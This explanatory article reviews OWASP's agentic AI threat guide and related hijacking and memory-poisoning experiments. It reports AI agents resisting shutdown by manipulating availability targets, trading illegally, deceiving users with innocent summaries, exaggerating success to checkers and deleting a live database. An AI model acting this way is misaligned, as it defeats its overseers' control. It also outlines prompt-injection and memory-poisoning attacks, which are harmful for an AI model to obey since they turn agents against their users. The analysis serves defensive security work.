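# OWASP's "Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations" (2025)

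## What the document is and how it was drafted

*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* is a free guide to the security of AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes software-security guidance, released it on 17 February 2025. An agent here is software in which a language model decides the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, which are functions, programs or outside services it can call. While a chatbot can explain a refund policy, an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and email the customer, so a mistake or an attack has consequences outside the conversation.

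The guide contains a reference architecture (a generic diagram of an agent's parts), a numbered list of threats, questions for determining which threats apply to a given system, and six groups of countermeasures that OWASP calls playbooks. It was written for developers, architects, test engineers and security staff. OWASP has replaced the original with version 1.1, released ten months later in December 2025, so readers today see the later wording.

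### One entry for systems that act

Before the guide, OWASP's main work on language models was the LLM Top 10, a ranked list of risks in applications built on them. Sotiropoulos (2026) summarises the 2025 edition in *Agentic Security*. The first entry is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type this text in (direct injection), or it can arrive in material the model reads, such as an email (indirect injection). Other entries cover leaks of sensitive data, poisoned training data and believable falsehoods. Only the sixth, "excessive agency", is mainly about systems that take actions. It covers models that gain powers through plug-ins and tools, including agents that choose their own tools and use each result to decide the next call.

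By late 2024 that did not adequately cover what developers were building. On 15 December 2024, OWASP announced the Agentic Security Initiative, the working group that wrote the guide. The announcement argued that agents add to the problem of excessive agency in several ways. An agent that refines its own plans may bypass its safeguards. Memory that lasts between sessions gives attackers a new target to corrupt, and tools create weak points where the autonomous model connects to outside systems. Groups of agents that communicate with one another also make it hard to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what the software does.

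Excessive agency has also since risen on the older list, from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the rise to practitioners' opinions, so the rise is more direct evidence of growing concern than of growing harm.

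### From announcement to release

The announcement promised two documents, a threat model and a guide to securing agentic systems, with review in January 2025 and publication in February. The Initiative published the threat model on schedule, nine weeks after the launch, and included countermeasures in it. Fuller advice for developers came later. In April 2025 the group applied its list of threats to multi-agent systems in OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), where it calls the February document its "master agentic threat taxonomy". The newest follow-up is OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), from November 2026.

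Volunteers produced the guide, and the February 2025 newsletter in which OWASP (2025) featured it also advertised for more volunteers. John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario led the Initiative. Sotiropoulos was then at the IT-services company Kainos and had earlier been a founding co-lead of the LLM Top 10. Del Rosario, according to OWASP, heads AI security for a business unit of the software company SAP. Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) acknowledges 39 contributors: the two co-leads, twelve core members and 25 others.

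| Employer | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Software, cloud and IT-services companies (e.g. SAP, Intuit, IBM, Meta) | 15 |
| Vendors of security products (e.g. Zenity, Trend Micro, CrowdStrike) | 8 |
| Small security and AI consultancies | 5 |
| Banks | 2 |
| Other businesses (Hilton, Lyft) | 2 |
| None given | 7 |

Of the 32 contributors with a known employer, 13 work for firms that sell security products or advice, though the line between vendor and consultancy could be drawn a little differently. None of the 32 works for an AI lab that specialises in frontier models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but one works for Meta and one for Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

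OWASP states that sponsors help pay for operations and outreach and receive public recognition but no "special governance considerations". That rule covers money, but a company can also contribute staff. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a security vendor, described itself as an official sponsor of the Initiative, and one of its employees sat on the core team. Nothing public suggests that this biased the text. Still, people who build monitoring products may be quick to see a need for monitoring, and the document's countermeasures call for a good deal of it.

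Seven people reviewed the document. Two of them, Steve Wilson and Scott Clinton, lead OWASP's own LLM project. The five outside reviewers include Apostol Vassilev, who leads work on adversarial AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The reviewers' participation does not mean that their employers endorsed the document.

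The acknowledgements probably date mostly from the first version. They list the reviewer Hyrum Anderson as chief technology officer of the security company Robust Intelligence, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario place him at Cisco in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post that accompanied version 1.1.

### What kind of evidence it is

The Initiative relied on expert judgement to produce the document, although the announcement spoke of a "fact-based compass". Experienced people read the existing literature, thought about how agents work and wrote down what could go wrong. They did not base the list on a count of incidents or measure how often attacks succeed. Some of the scenarios retell reported events, while others are invented, and OWASP labels its smart-home example hypothetical. There were perhaps few recorded incidents to count in early 2025, but OWASP (2026) reports that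 research for the 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 drew on thousands of real incidents.

OWASP credits earlier work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), academic researchers and vendors, and names one vendor-led list, from the company Precize. Some of the people behind these sources also contributed to the guide. Precize's online repository, *Agentic-AI-Top10-Vulnerability* (2024), dates from 15 November 2024, a month before the Initiative's launch, and its stated purpose was to create an OWASP Top 10 for agents. The list then came out separately as Precize's *Top 10 Agentic AI Security Risks*, with a foreword that stresses its independence and counts more than 50 participants from 20 organisations. Two of its credited significant contributors, Ken Huang and Rakshith Aralimatti, were also core members at OWASP, so agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than agreement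 between unconnected groups would be.

Neither the guide, the announcement nor OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page explains how members proposed, merged or dropped threats. The page mentions working groups, discussion channels and expert reviewers, and Sotiropoulos describes the peer review as open and transparent, but these accounts only cover who could comment. Readers can't tell whether a given threat is there because several teams had demonstrated it or because one contributor argued well for it. They also can't tell what the group considered and left out.

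### A threat model without a formal method

A threat model is a structured account of a system's parts, what could go wrong with each and what to do about it. OWASP takes its four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by practitioners. A team asks what it is building, how that could fail or be attacked, what defences it will use, and whether its analysis was thorough enough.

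The reference architecture addresses the first question, the numbered threats address the second, and the playbooks address the third. No chapter addresses the fourth, though the playbooks' advice on monitoring and logging would help someone answer it.

Security engineers already had formal methods for this work. In the best known, STRIDE, the analyst checks each part of a system for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP objects that STRIDE and similar methods grew out of traditional software flaws and need extending before they fit AI. Eleven days before the guide came out, Huang (2025) presented one such extension, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. MAESTRO is designed for agents, and it divides a system into architectural layers so that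 the analyst can look for threats in each.

The Initiative did not adopt MAESTRO either, although its inventor was on the core team. OWASP says that formal methods can put off newcomers who are still trying to understand the technology, and that MAESTRO also covers conventional machine-learning and application threats, which OWASP wanted to leave to its other guides. It still recommends that organisations pick a method that suits them, and mentions what MAESTRO adds for agents.

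Drawing up the list by discussion is a reasonable choice for an introduction, but readers then have to rely on the participants to have covered every component. A method that makes the analyst ask the same questions of every component would give some assurance that none was skipped. The lack of any record of the discussion therefore matters more than it otherwise would.

### The parts of an agent

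The architecture in version 1.1 starts from a single agent and has five kinds of component.

The application is the program the user interacts with. It has built-in agent functions and works on the user's behalf, often after the user has logged off. The agent itself is the code inside the application that accepts requests in ordinary language (sometimes with images, sound or files) and manages the work. Developers usually build it on an existing framework such as LangChain or CrewAI. The agent uses one or more language models, which may run locally or on another company's servers, to reason about what to do next.

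The services come next and include built-in functions, local programs and outside systems such as a mail server or a payment provider. The framework may offer its own interface for calling these tools, or the model may return text that specifies a function and its inputs, which the agent then runs. In the second case, the model only produces a request and ordinary code determines whether to carry it out, so one obvious place for a security check is between the request and its execution.

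The last group is supporting storage. Agent memory is information that an agent keeps within a session (short-term) or across sessions (long-term), and long-term memory needs a store outside the model. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. OWASP acknowledges that these collections could count as tools, but draws them separately because so many applications use them.

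A request to summarise an inbox passes through nearly all of these parts:

1. The user types the request into the application, which hands it to the agent.
2. The agent combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything useful from memory, and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model returns a call to the mail tool, and the agent runs it with the user's access rights.
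4. The mail service returns the messages, and the agent sends their text to the model.
5. The model returns a summary or asks for another tool.
6. The agent shows the user the result, and may save a note to long-term memory.

The risk arises when the agent sends the emails to the model, because anyone can write an email and its text enters the same input as the user's request. No reliable barrier separates material to summarise from instructions to follow. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker's email contains hidden instructions that lead the assistant to search the user's files for sensitive information and send what it finds to the attacker in a calendar invitation. Every tool works as intended, and every call is within the user's permissions. If the agent also saves the attacker's text to memory, the instructions can reappear in later sessions, even after the email is gone.

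This problem closely resembles what security engineers call the "confused deputy", in which a program takes orders from someone with less authority, who tricks it into using its authority for them. In the inbox case, the agent has access to the user's files that the attacker lacks.

A multi-agent system adds messages between agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the work. In the inbox example, a coordinator might have one agent read the mail and another manage the calendar. The first agent's summary then reaches the coordinator as a message from inside the system, even if a stranger's email shaped its content. Each such handover can make it harder to tell where a piece of text came from.

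The drawing shows planning, memory handling and other functions as separate boxes, but according to OWASP, most developers build them into the agent's software instead of running them as independent services. An engineer who wants to inspect what passes between these parts may therefore have no network connection to monitor, and may have to put the check in the agent's code.

### Telling the two versions apart

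Sotiropoulos and colleagues call version 1.1 a "minor update", which they synchronised with the Agentic Top 10, the Initiative's ranked list of agent risks published the same month. Version 1.1 adds two threats, T16 on the protocols that agents use to communicate and T17 on the supply chain. It also adds mentions of Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and it cites papers from June 2025, after the original came out in February.

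The revision left some inconsistencies. Version 1.1 still says that the group had introduced no new supply-chain threat because the LLM Top 10 already covered the subject, but a few pages later it introduces one as T17. The table of contents lists the acknowledgements on page 45, but they are on page 50. The most likely explanation is that the editors kept the old page numbers, which would make the revision about five pages longer than the original.

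Outside accounts from before December 2025 confirm the main outline of version 1.0. Torkura (2025), in the April slides *Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, reports fifteen threats, T1 to T15, and reproduces a definition of T1 identical to the current one. InfoQ's September article *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* (2025), excerpted by the aggregator Briefly, also counts fifteen threats. It describes a reference architecture too, but groups the parts into four: memory, tools, planning and orchestration.

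Smaller changes are harder to date. The countermeasures for T2 now include limits on how often an agent may use a tool. Torkura's slides don't mention these limits, but the slides are a summary, so the document may have included them all along.

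## The fifteen threats and the questions that sort them

OWASP numbers the threats T1 to T15, but the numbers are not a ranking. A team finds the threats that apply to its agent by answering six yes-or-no questions, which OWASP calls the decision path. Each "yes" adds a group of threats. The table lists the threats in the order of the questions, with some names shortened and examples taken from version 1.1.

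| Question | Threat | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 Goal manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | A tool returns text with hidden instructions, and the agent treats them as part of its task |
| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | The agent breaks rules or misleads people in pursuit of a goal | A trading agent makes unauthorised trades to meet a profit target |
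| | T8 Untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to reconstruct what an agent did | A financial system logs a fraudulent transaction only in part |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory | A travel agent comes to record chartered flights as free |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination | A plausible falsehood from the model (a hallucination) feeds into later steps and spreads | A false treatment guideline distorts one medical recommendation after another |
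| 3. Does it act through tools? | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into harmful use of tools it is allowed to use | A booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | An agent with access to personnel systems also reaches finance data |
| | T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services | A flood of requests uses up the agent's quota with an outside service |
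| | T11 Unexpected code execution | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code | An agent that manages servers writes a script that extracts secrets and turns off logging |
| 4. Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a user or an agent | An email agent sends malicious messages in its owner's name |
| 5. Does it need people in order to work? | T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | An attacker swamps the reviewers | Tired reviewers approve requests in a hurry |
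| | T15 Human manipulation | An attacker exploits people's trust in the agent | An assistant swaps a supplier's bank details for the attacker's, and an employee pays |
| 6. Does it consist of several agents? | T12 Communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | Forged messages suggest that the agents have reached agreement |
| | T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system | A rogue agent poses as the one that approves payments |
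| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another | Two agents pass a request back and forth until the system assumes that someone has checked it |

### Planning and memory

Goal manipulation (T6) relies on the same weakness as prompt injection, but planning gives the attacker more time to use it. Because an agent pursues a goal over many steps, an attacker can add small, plausible sub-goals one by one until the agent is working towards something else. An attacker can also disrupt the agent without giving it a new goal. In one scenario, the agent keeps reviewing its own reasoning and never reaches a decision.

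In misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), an agent may be pursuing its owner's goal, but by harmful or deceptive means. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent manipulates its system's availability targets to avoid being shut down. In another, an agent learns of a planned merger and illegally trades on the information. OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination because the agent is reasoning towards a goal rather than making a random error.

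Memory poisoning (T1) affects long-term and short-term memory differently. A false entry in long-term memory can influence the agent long after the attacker has gone, along with every other agent that shares the memory. In a customer-service scenario, one false refund policy leads to wrong decisions across the system. Short-term memory is vulnerable because it is small. An attacker can spread an attempt to gain administrator access over several sessions, so that the agent never has enough of it in memory to recognise the pattern.

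Cascading hallucination (T5) can begin without an attacker. When a chatbot produces a falsehood, the user reads it and may notice, but an agent may save the falsehood to memory and later treat it as fact, or pass it to another agent. In OWASP's financial example, one agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents accept that judgment and act on it.

OWASP nevertheless calls the threat "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and in most of its scenarios an attacker supplies the false information. A planted exchange rate is not really a hallucination, and once the agent has stored it, the attack is hard to distinguish from memory poisoning.

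### Tools, permissions and other agents

Tool misuse (T2) requires no permissions beyond those the agent already has. The harm can come from a tool's inputs, as with the 500 seats, or from the order of the calls. A customer-service agent may have good reasons to look up customer records and to send email, but doing one after the other can leak the records. Checking each call separately could miss this. InfoQ's article, in the excerpts on Briefly, adds that an agent which passes an attacker's text to a tool exposes any flaws in the tool. Anyone who can send the agent a message may then be able to reach an old weakness in an internal program.

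Privilege compromise (T3) concerns permissions that are too broad, last too long or pass to the wrong party. These problems are more likely with agents because they can inherit access from a user's session or a service account, and can take on new roles as they work. In one scenario, an attacker gets an agent to assume temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploits a faulty setting to keep them.

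The confused deputy could reasonably be classed as either T2 or T3. The agent has valid permissions and the attacker doesn't, which matches the definition of T2, but Torkura gives it as an example of T3. In practice, a careful team would both narrow the agent's access and check whose request it is carrying out.

A rogue agent (T13) may be malicious from the start or compromised later by an attacker. It is dangerous because other agents already trust it. It can route a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, each of which approves a fragment, so that the payment avoids a manual check. OWASP also describes an "infectious backdoor", in which hidden malicious logic in one agent's output spreads to the agents that read it. In communication poisoning (T12), an attacker only needs a way to alter the messages between agents, not a rogue agent. In a human attack (T14), a person abuses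 the rules by which agents hand work to one another.

### One agent, nine threats

OWASP works through three example systems, although its introduction refers to four. The last is an agent that extracts information from employees' expense claims, processes the attached documents and routes them through the company's financial workflow. OWASP lists nine threats for it.

Several threats start with what a claimant submits. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to prioritize speed over security, so it approves large payments without verification (T6). A malformed but valid invoice causes it to export customer records and email them to the attacker (T2). A crafted request exploits a weak role check to move the agent from a restricted role to an administrator's (T3). An attacker can also repeatedly submit slightly altered fraudulent claims until an agent that at first flagged them accepts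 them as normal (T1). An attacker can also exploit the agent's deadlines to get fraudulent claims through ahead of the security checks (T7).

The remaining four involve people, records or other agents. An injected instruction makes the agent escalate thousands of trivial requests, and the reviewers approve a large fraud along with them (T10). False information passed between agents produces fake reconciliation reports that hide withdrawals (T12). A compromised personnel agent grants fraudulent pay rises, which the payroll system pays (T13). The attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent delete the evidence (T8).

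OWASP leaves out T4, T5, T9, T11, T14 and T15 without giving reasons, though most of them seem to apply under its own questions. The system has memory, which adds T5, human reviewers, which add T15, and several agents, which add T14. It also uses tools, which adds T4 and T11, and presumably has user accounts, which adds T9. Only T11 is easy to dismiss, since nothing in the description suggests that the agent writes or runs code.

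The omission of T5 is the hardest to defend. *Case Studies*, part of a playbook for the layered method MAESTRO, covers the same kind of expense agent. The pattern it ranks as most dangerous starts when the model hallucinates an expense rule. A search of the policy documents then returns a passage that seems to support the rule, and the agent approves the claim.

The decision path can therefore shorten the list for a simple agent with no memory and no other agents around it, but for a typical business system it leaves nearly every threat on the list, and the team has to judge for itself which ones are realistic. The fourth question is also flawed, because a team whose system doesn't authenticate anyone would truthfully answer "no" and skip identity spoofing, even though identities are easiest to fake in such a system.

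### Do chatbots have the same problems?

InfoQ objected that most of the fifteen threats also occur in other systems built on language models, such as chatbots, and that OWASP had already documented them elsewhere. It named tool misuse as the major new threat. OWASP describes its threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". Both can be true, since a variation on an old threat is still partly old. Defenders need to know whether the variation requires a different response, and the answer differs among three of the entries that OWASP links to its LLM Top 10.

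Memory poisoning (T1) has the best case for being a new threat. The older list has an entry on data and model poisoning, but OWASP describes that entry as concerned with static data, while T1 covers what an agent stores as it runs. An ordinary user may be able to poison an agent's memory without access to the training data. The fix also differs, because an operator can delete a false memory but may have to retrain a poisoned model. However, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much the same weakness, so the new element is lasting memory, not the ability to act.

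Goal manipulation (T6) is closer to its counterpart, prompt injection. OWASP argues that T6 goes further because an attacker can shift an agent's long-term reasoning. The consequences do differ, which gives defenders a reason to watch how an agent's plans change over time. But the attacker gets in the same way, and in one T6 scenario the attacker simply tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and misuse its tools.

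Tool misuse (T2), which InfoQ calls a major new threat, is new compared with the threats to a chatbot that only talks, but it has the weakest claim to being new within OWASP's own work. OWASP concedes that its older entry on excessive agency partly covers tool misuse, but argues that agents differ from earlier applications because they keep memory between sessions and delegate to other agents. However, the older entry already covered agents that use tools, and OWASP lists separate threats for memory (T1) and delegation (T14).

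Whether InfoQ is right to say "most" depends on what counts as a chatbot. At least six threats (T2, T3, T11, T12, T13 and T14) require tools, delegated permissions or several agents, so they don't apply to a plain chatbot. Some of the other nine require lasting memory or human reviewers. InfoQ's objection is stronger if it is about causes, since attackers can use prompt injection to start a large share of the scenarios.

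Academic research offers some support for treating agents separately. In *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that agents face a different set of threats than chatbots do. They sorted the studies with a version of OWASP's decision path cut to four groups: planning, tools, memory and multi-agent systems. But they had excluded studies of general language-model security, so they had no comparison group, and their conclusion partly reflects how they chose the papers. They also cite a more relevant result, that a model which is safe as a chatbot may carry out harmful actions once it has tools.

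### Overlaps and gaps

"Agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in an attacker's data and then acts on it, appears under both T2 and T6. Torkura's slides already place it under T2 in April 2025, so at least the T2 placement predates version 1.1. For the inbox attack on an office assistant, the category depends only on how the stolen data leaves. OWASP files the attack under T2 if the data leaves in a calendar invitation, and under T6 if it leaves through a link that the user clicks. In another T2 scenario, an attacker changes the agent's goal so that it runs a malicious command. That scenario would fit T2, T6 and T11 equally well.

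One way to read the overlap is that T6 describes how an attacker takes control and T2 describes what the attacker then does with it. The overlap does little harm to someone designing an agent, since finding the same attack twice is better than missing it. It is more of a problem for anyone counting incidents by threat, because two analysts could label the same event differently and both be right.

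The two definitions of T7 are a more serious inconsistency. In the summary table, OWASP says the threat arises "without direct malicious input", but in the decision path it includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The worked examples are similarly divided. A smart-home agent approves suspicious access requests to avoid annoying its users, which requires no manipulation of the agent. An office assistant follows an attacker's emailed instructions to send data out while showing the user an innocent summary. Screening incoming text might prevent the second problem but not the first, which comes from the agent's priorities. A team that reads T7 as one more kind of attack could easily overlook problems like the smart-home agent's, which no other entry covers well.

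*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes 17 more classes of threat and judges that the Initiative's follow-up guide covers seven of them partly and ten not at all. Failures without an attacker are also prominent among these classes. In one, a task changes a little each time one agent passes it to the next. In another, an agent that nobody has compromised exaggerates its success to the agent that checks its work, to protect its own score. T13 can't include that case because it requires a malicious or compromised agent, but T7 can because its definition doesn't require an attacker.

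Not all of their criticisms apply to the original document. For example, they fault the guide for treating hallucinations as isolated events, but T5 is specifically about how hallucinations spread. Their scenarios are illustrations, so they show that the gaps are plausible but not how often such failures happen.

OWASP doesn't rate the threats by likelihood or severity. A team that has finished the decision path knows which threats might apply but not which to deal with first. Nothing in the paper ranks a takeover of the payment system above a slow leak of files. OWASP has a separate project, AIVSS, for scoring the severity of agent risks.

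### T16, T17 and a clash of numbers

The two threats added in version 1.1 belong to the third question, on tools. T16 covers abuse of the protocols that connect agents to the outside world, chiefly Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An attacker might send a response through MCP that the agent mistakes for trusted context, or publish a tool with a misleading description so that an agent calls it under false assumptions. T16 overlaps with T12, which already had a scenario about flaws in the protocols between agents.

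In T17, the supply chain threat, an attacker tampers with a model, software library, prompt template or other component before it reaches the agent. In OWASP's example, an office assistant loads a poisoned template and starts to suggest steps that leak customer data. OWASP also includes a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database. OWASP attributes this partly to poor separation between test and live systems and to tools that ran without isolation. The case fits T17 badly because nobody had tampered with a component.

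The new numbers conflict with those in *Threat Taxonomy*, which comes from the same MAESTRO playbook as the expense-agent analysis and extends the original fifteen threats with entries numbered up to T47. Its T16 and T17 are unrelated to protocols or supply chains. T16 is "model inconsistency", where the expense agent approves a receipt on one occasion and flags the same receipt on another. T17 is "semantic drift", where the agent applies old rules because nobody has updated its searchable copy of the policy.

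*Threat Taxonomy* describes the extra numbers as local to the playbook and not official, but they may have come from OWASP. The playbook's case studies derive from the multi-agent guide that OWASP published in April 2025. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, that guide has 25 threat categories, ten more than the February document. If the numbers did start there, OWASP gave T16 and T17 new meanings eight months after first using them. Either way, a reference to T16 or T17 is ambiguous unless it also names the threat.

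## The six playbooks and what experiments say about them

OWASP groups its countermeasures into six playbooks, one for each question in the decision path. The measures in each playbook are proactive (prevention), reactive (response) or detective (monitoring). The table lists the main measures in version 1.1.

| Playbook and goal | Threats | Proactive | Reactive | Detective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
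| 1. Stop attackers from manipulating the agent's reasoning | T6, T7, T8 | Restrict tools; compare behaviour with the agent's role | Block unexpected changes of goal | Keep tamper-proof logs; flag decisions that go from "denied" to "approved" |
| 2. Keep false information out of memory | T1, T5 | Validate entries before saving them; separate users' sessions; record sources | Recheck suspect entries; roll memory back | Track how stored knowledge changes |
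| 3. Prevent unauthorised actions through tools and the supply chain | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Run tools in isolation; grant access only when needed; sign components | Log every tool call; require approval for financial, medical or administrative actions | Suspend processes that use too many resources; monitor components for compromise |
| 4. Protect identities and permissions | T3, T9, T16 | Limit permissions to the agent's role; use short-lived credentials | Make elevated permissions expire; require a second approval for changes to authentication | Flag unusual privileged actions and repeated failed logins |
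| 5. Protect human reviewers | T10, T15 | Automate low-risk approvals; limit notifications; share work among reviewers | Block unexpected changes of goal | Log the occasions when people overrule the agent |
| 6. Secure communication between agents | T12, T13, T14 | Authenticate and encrypt messages; require several agents to approve risky actions | Isolate rogue agents and revoke their privileges | Flag contradictory decisions and unusual requests |

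The chapter needed another edit. Its introduction announces five playbooks, but six follow. The introduction also says that Playbook 5 covers memory integrity, but none of that playbook's measures mention memory. Six of Playbook 5's 13 measures, including all its reactive and detective ones, are copied word for word from Playbook 1. The two reactive measures check for an agent that keeps changing its goals, which does little to help a reviewer overwhelmed by requests.

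OWASP also applies the three labels loosely. It labels user approval for a payment as reactive, although the user approves before the money moves. It labels automatic suspension of a runaway process as detective, although suspending the process is a response. A team checking whether it has enough prevention should therefore go by what each measure does rather than by its label. Version 1.1 probably added the supply-chain measures in Playbook 3, as it did T17.

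### A false refund policy, from entry to rollback

To illustrate Playbook 2, suppose a customer tells a support agent that the company now refunds purchases without a receipt, and the agent is about to save this claim to a memory that other agents share.

The proactive measures apply before the agent saves anything. Software scans the proposed entry for anomalies and records its source. If the company only accepts policies from its own policy database, the software rejects the entry at this point. If the entry gets through, session isolation still keeps one customer's claims out of another's conversation. OWASP also recommends that other agents or an outside system validate any entry that will last beyond the session, and that "probabilistic truth-checking" compare it with trusted sources.

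If the false policy gets through anyway, the reactive measures are to monitor memory for unexpected or unusually frequent changes, rerun the validation on suspect entries, and restore an earlier snapshot. The detective measures keep each entry's history so an investigator can find out where the policy came from and how it spread.

Rollback has two limits that the playbook doesn't discuss. It removes the false policy but does not recover refunds that the agents have already paid. It may also delete legitimate entries that the agents saved after the snapshot, and the later an operator discovers the problem, the more of these entries may be lost.

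### Established practice and unsolved problems

Much of the advice is ordinary security engineering. Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions its job requires. A sandbox runs a tool in isolation, so that a malicious command can't reach the rest of the system. Credentials that expire are useful to a thief only for a limited time, and signed logs make tampering visible. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts also recommends that organisations fit the risks of agents into their existing security model.

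These measures work even if the attack fools the model. If an expense agent has no permission to email anyone outside the company, a malicious invoice can't cause it to send such an email. The measures help less when the harmful action is one the agent needs to be able to take, such as approving a claim.

Other measures depend on research results that may not exist. OWASP doesn't explain how to calculate the probability that a new memory is true, or the trust scores that several playbooks use. For T7 it recommends deception detection, which would need a reliable way to tell an honest account of an agent's reasoning from a false one. In the threat table, OWASP acknowledges that work on T7 is at an early stage and that no cryptographic method yet exists to attest to a language model's integrity. But the playbooks list truth-checking alongside session isolation without indicating that truth-checking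 is much harder to build.

### Experiments on agent hijacking

The entry on tool misuse (T2) refers readers to a NIST article on agent hijacking, evidently *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The article came out in January 2025, a month before the guide.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task and then reads data that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time.

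The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of the office tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they could retry. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when CAISI allowed 25. T2's countermeasure of limiting how often an agent may use a tool doesn't limit how many emails an attacker can send the agent.

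The model is now two years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked much more often than others, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. A team's choice of model is therefore a security decision, though none of the six playbooks treats it as one.

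Neither exercise tested a playbook. Their main lesson for defenders is that a countermeasure may stop known attacks but fail against someone who has studied it.

### How often poisoned memories work

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the memory studies, tested six models with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The attacker wanted to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user in 500 pairs, and to change its actions in the other 200. The researchers measured separately whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether it then affected the assistant's behaviour.

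When the models managed their own memory, they saved between 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about conversation. For false memories about actions, they saved between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4). A separate memory manager retrieved the false entry at least 90% of the time when the user later asked about something related, and at most 18% of the time otherwise.

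Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often the attack succeeded across all three stages combined. With the separate memory manager and a related request, it succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversation tests and 3% to 66% of action tests. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. A poisoned memory can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and still do harm when a related subject comes up.

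They then tried several defences. Telling the model not to form memories from outside documents barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 97% of the conversational memories. Instructions refined automatically by a program reduced that rate to zero. The models could still save memories when users asked them to, so this defence barely reduced their usefulness, but it wasn't dependable. On Kimi-K2.6 the refined instructions reduced the rate to 6%, and an attack adapted to the defence brought it back up to 65%.

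An agent that already has accurate memories may be harder to poison. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that answers questions about medical records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate entries in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded less than 7% of the time. This suggests that tests on empty memories overstate the danger, but the experiment involved a single pair of patients and older models, and success rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three.

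### Screening and trust scores

Playbook 2 begins with validation, and two studies show how hard this is. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory product made by his own company. He added 360 plainly worded false statements to the stored material, making up about 1.2% of it. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a long-term memory benchmark, fell from 85% to 30%.

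The product's content filter refused none of the 360 statements, although it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test. Hidden instructions are easier to catch because they look unusual, which false statements don't. For example, one false memory gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The filter would need the right number to detect the error, and if that number were available, the agent would hardly need the memory. "Probabilistic truth-checking" has the same problem whenever no trusted source holds the answer, which is usually the case for personal facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which covers a wider range of attacks, also finds that defences against prompt injection do not protect against memory poisoning.

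Karunanidhi next tested whether the agent could favour memories from trusted sources, which is close to OWASP's advice to limit the use of unverified ones. The product ranks memories mainly by a weighted sum:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust in the source

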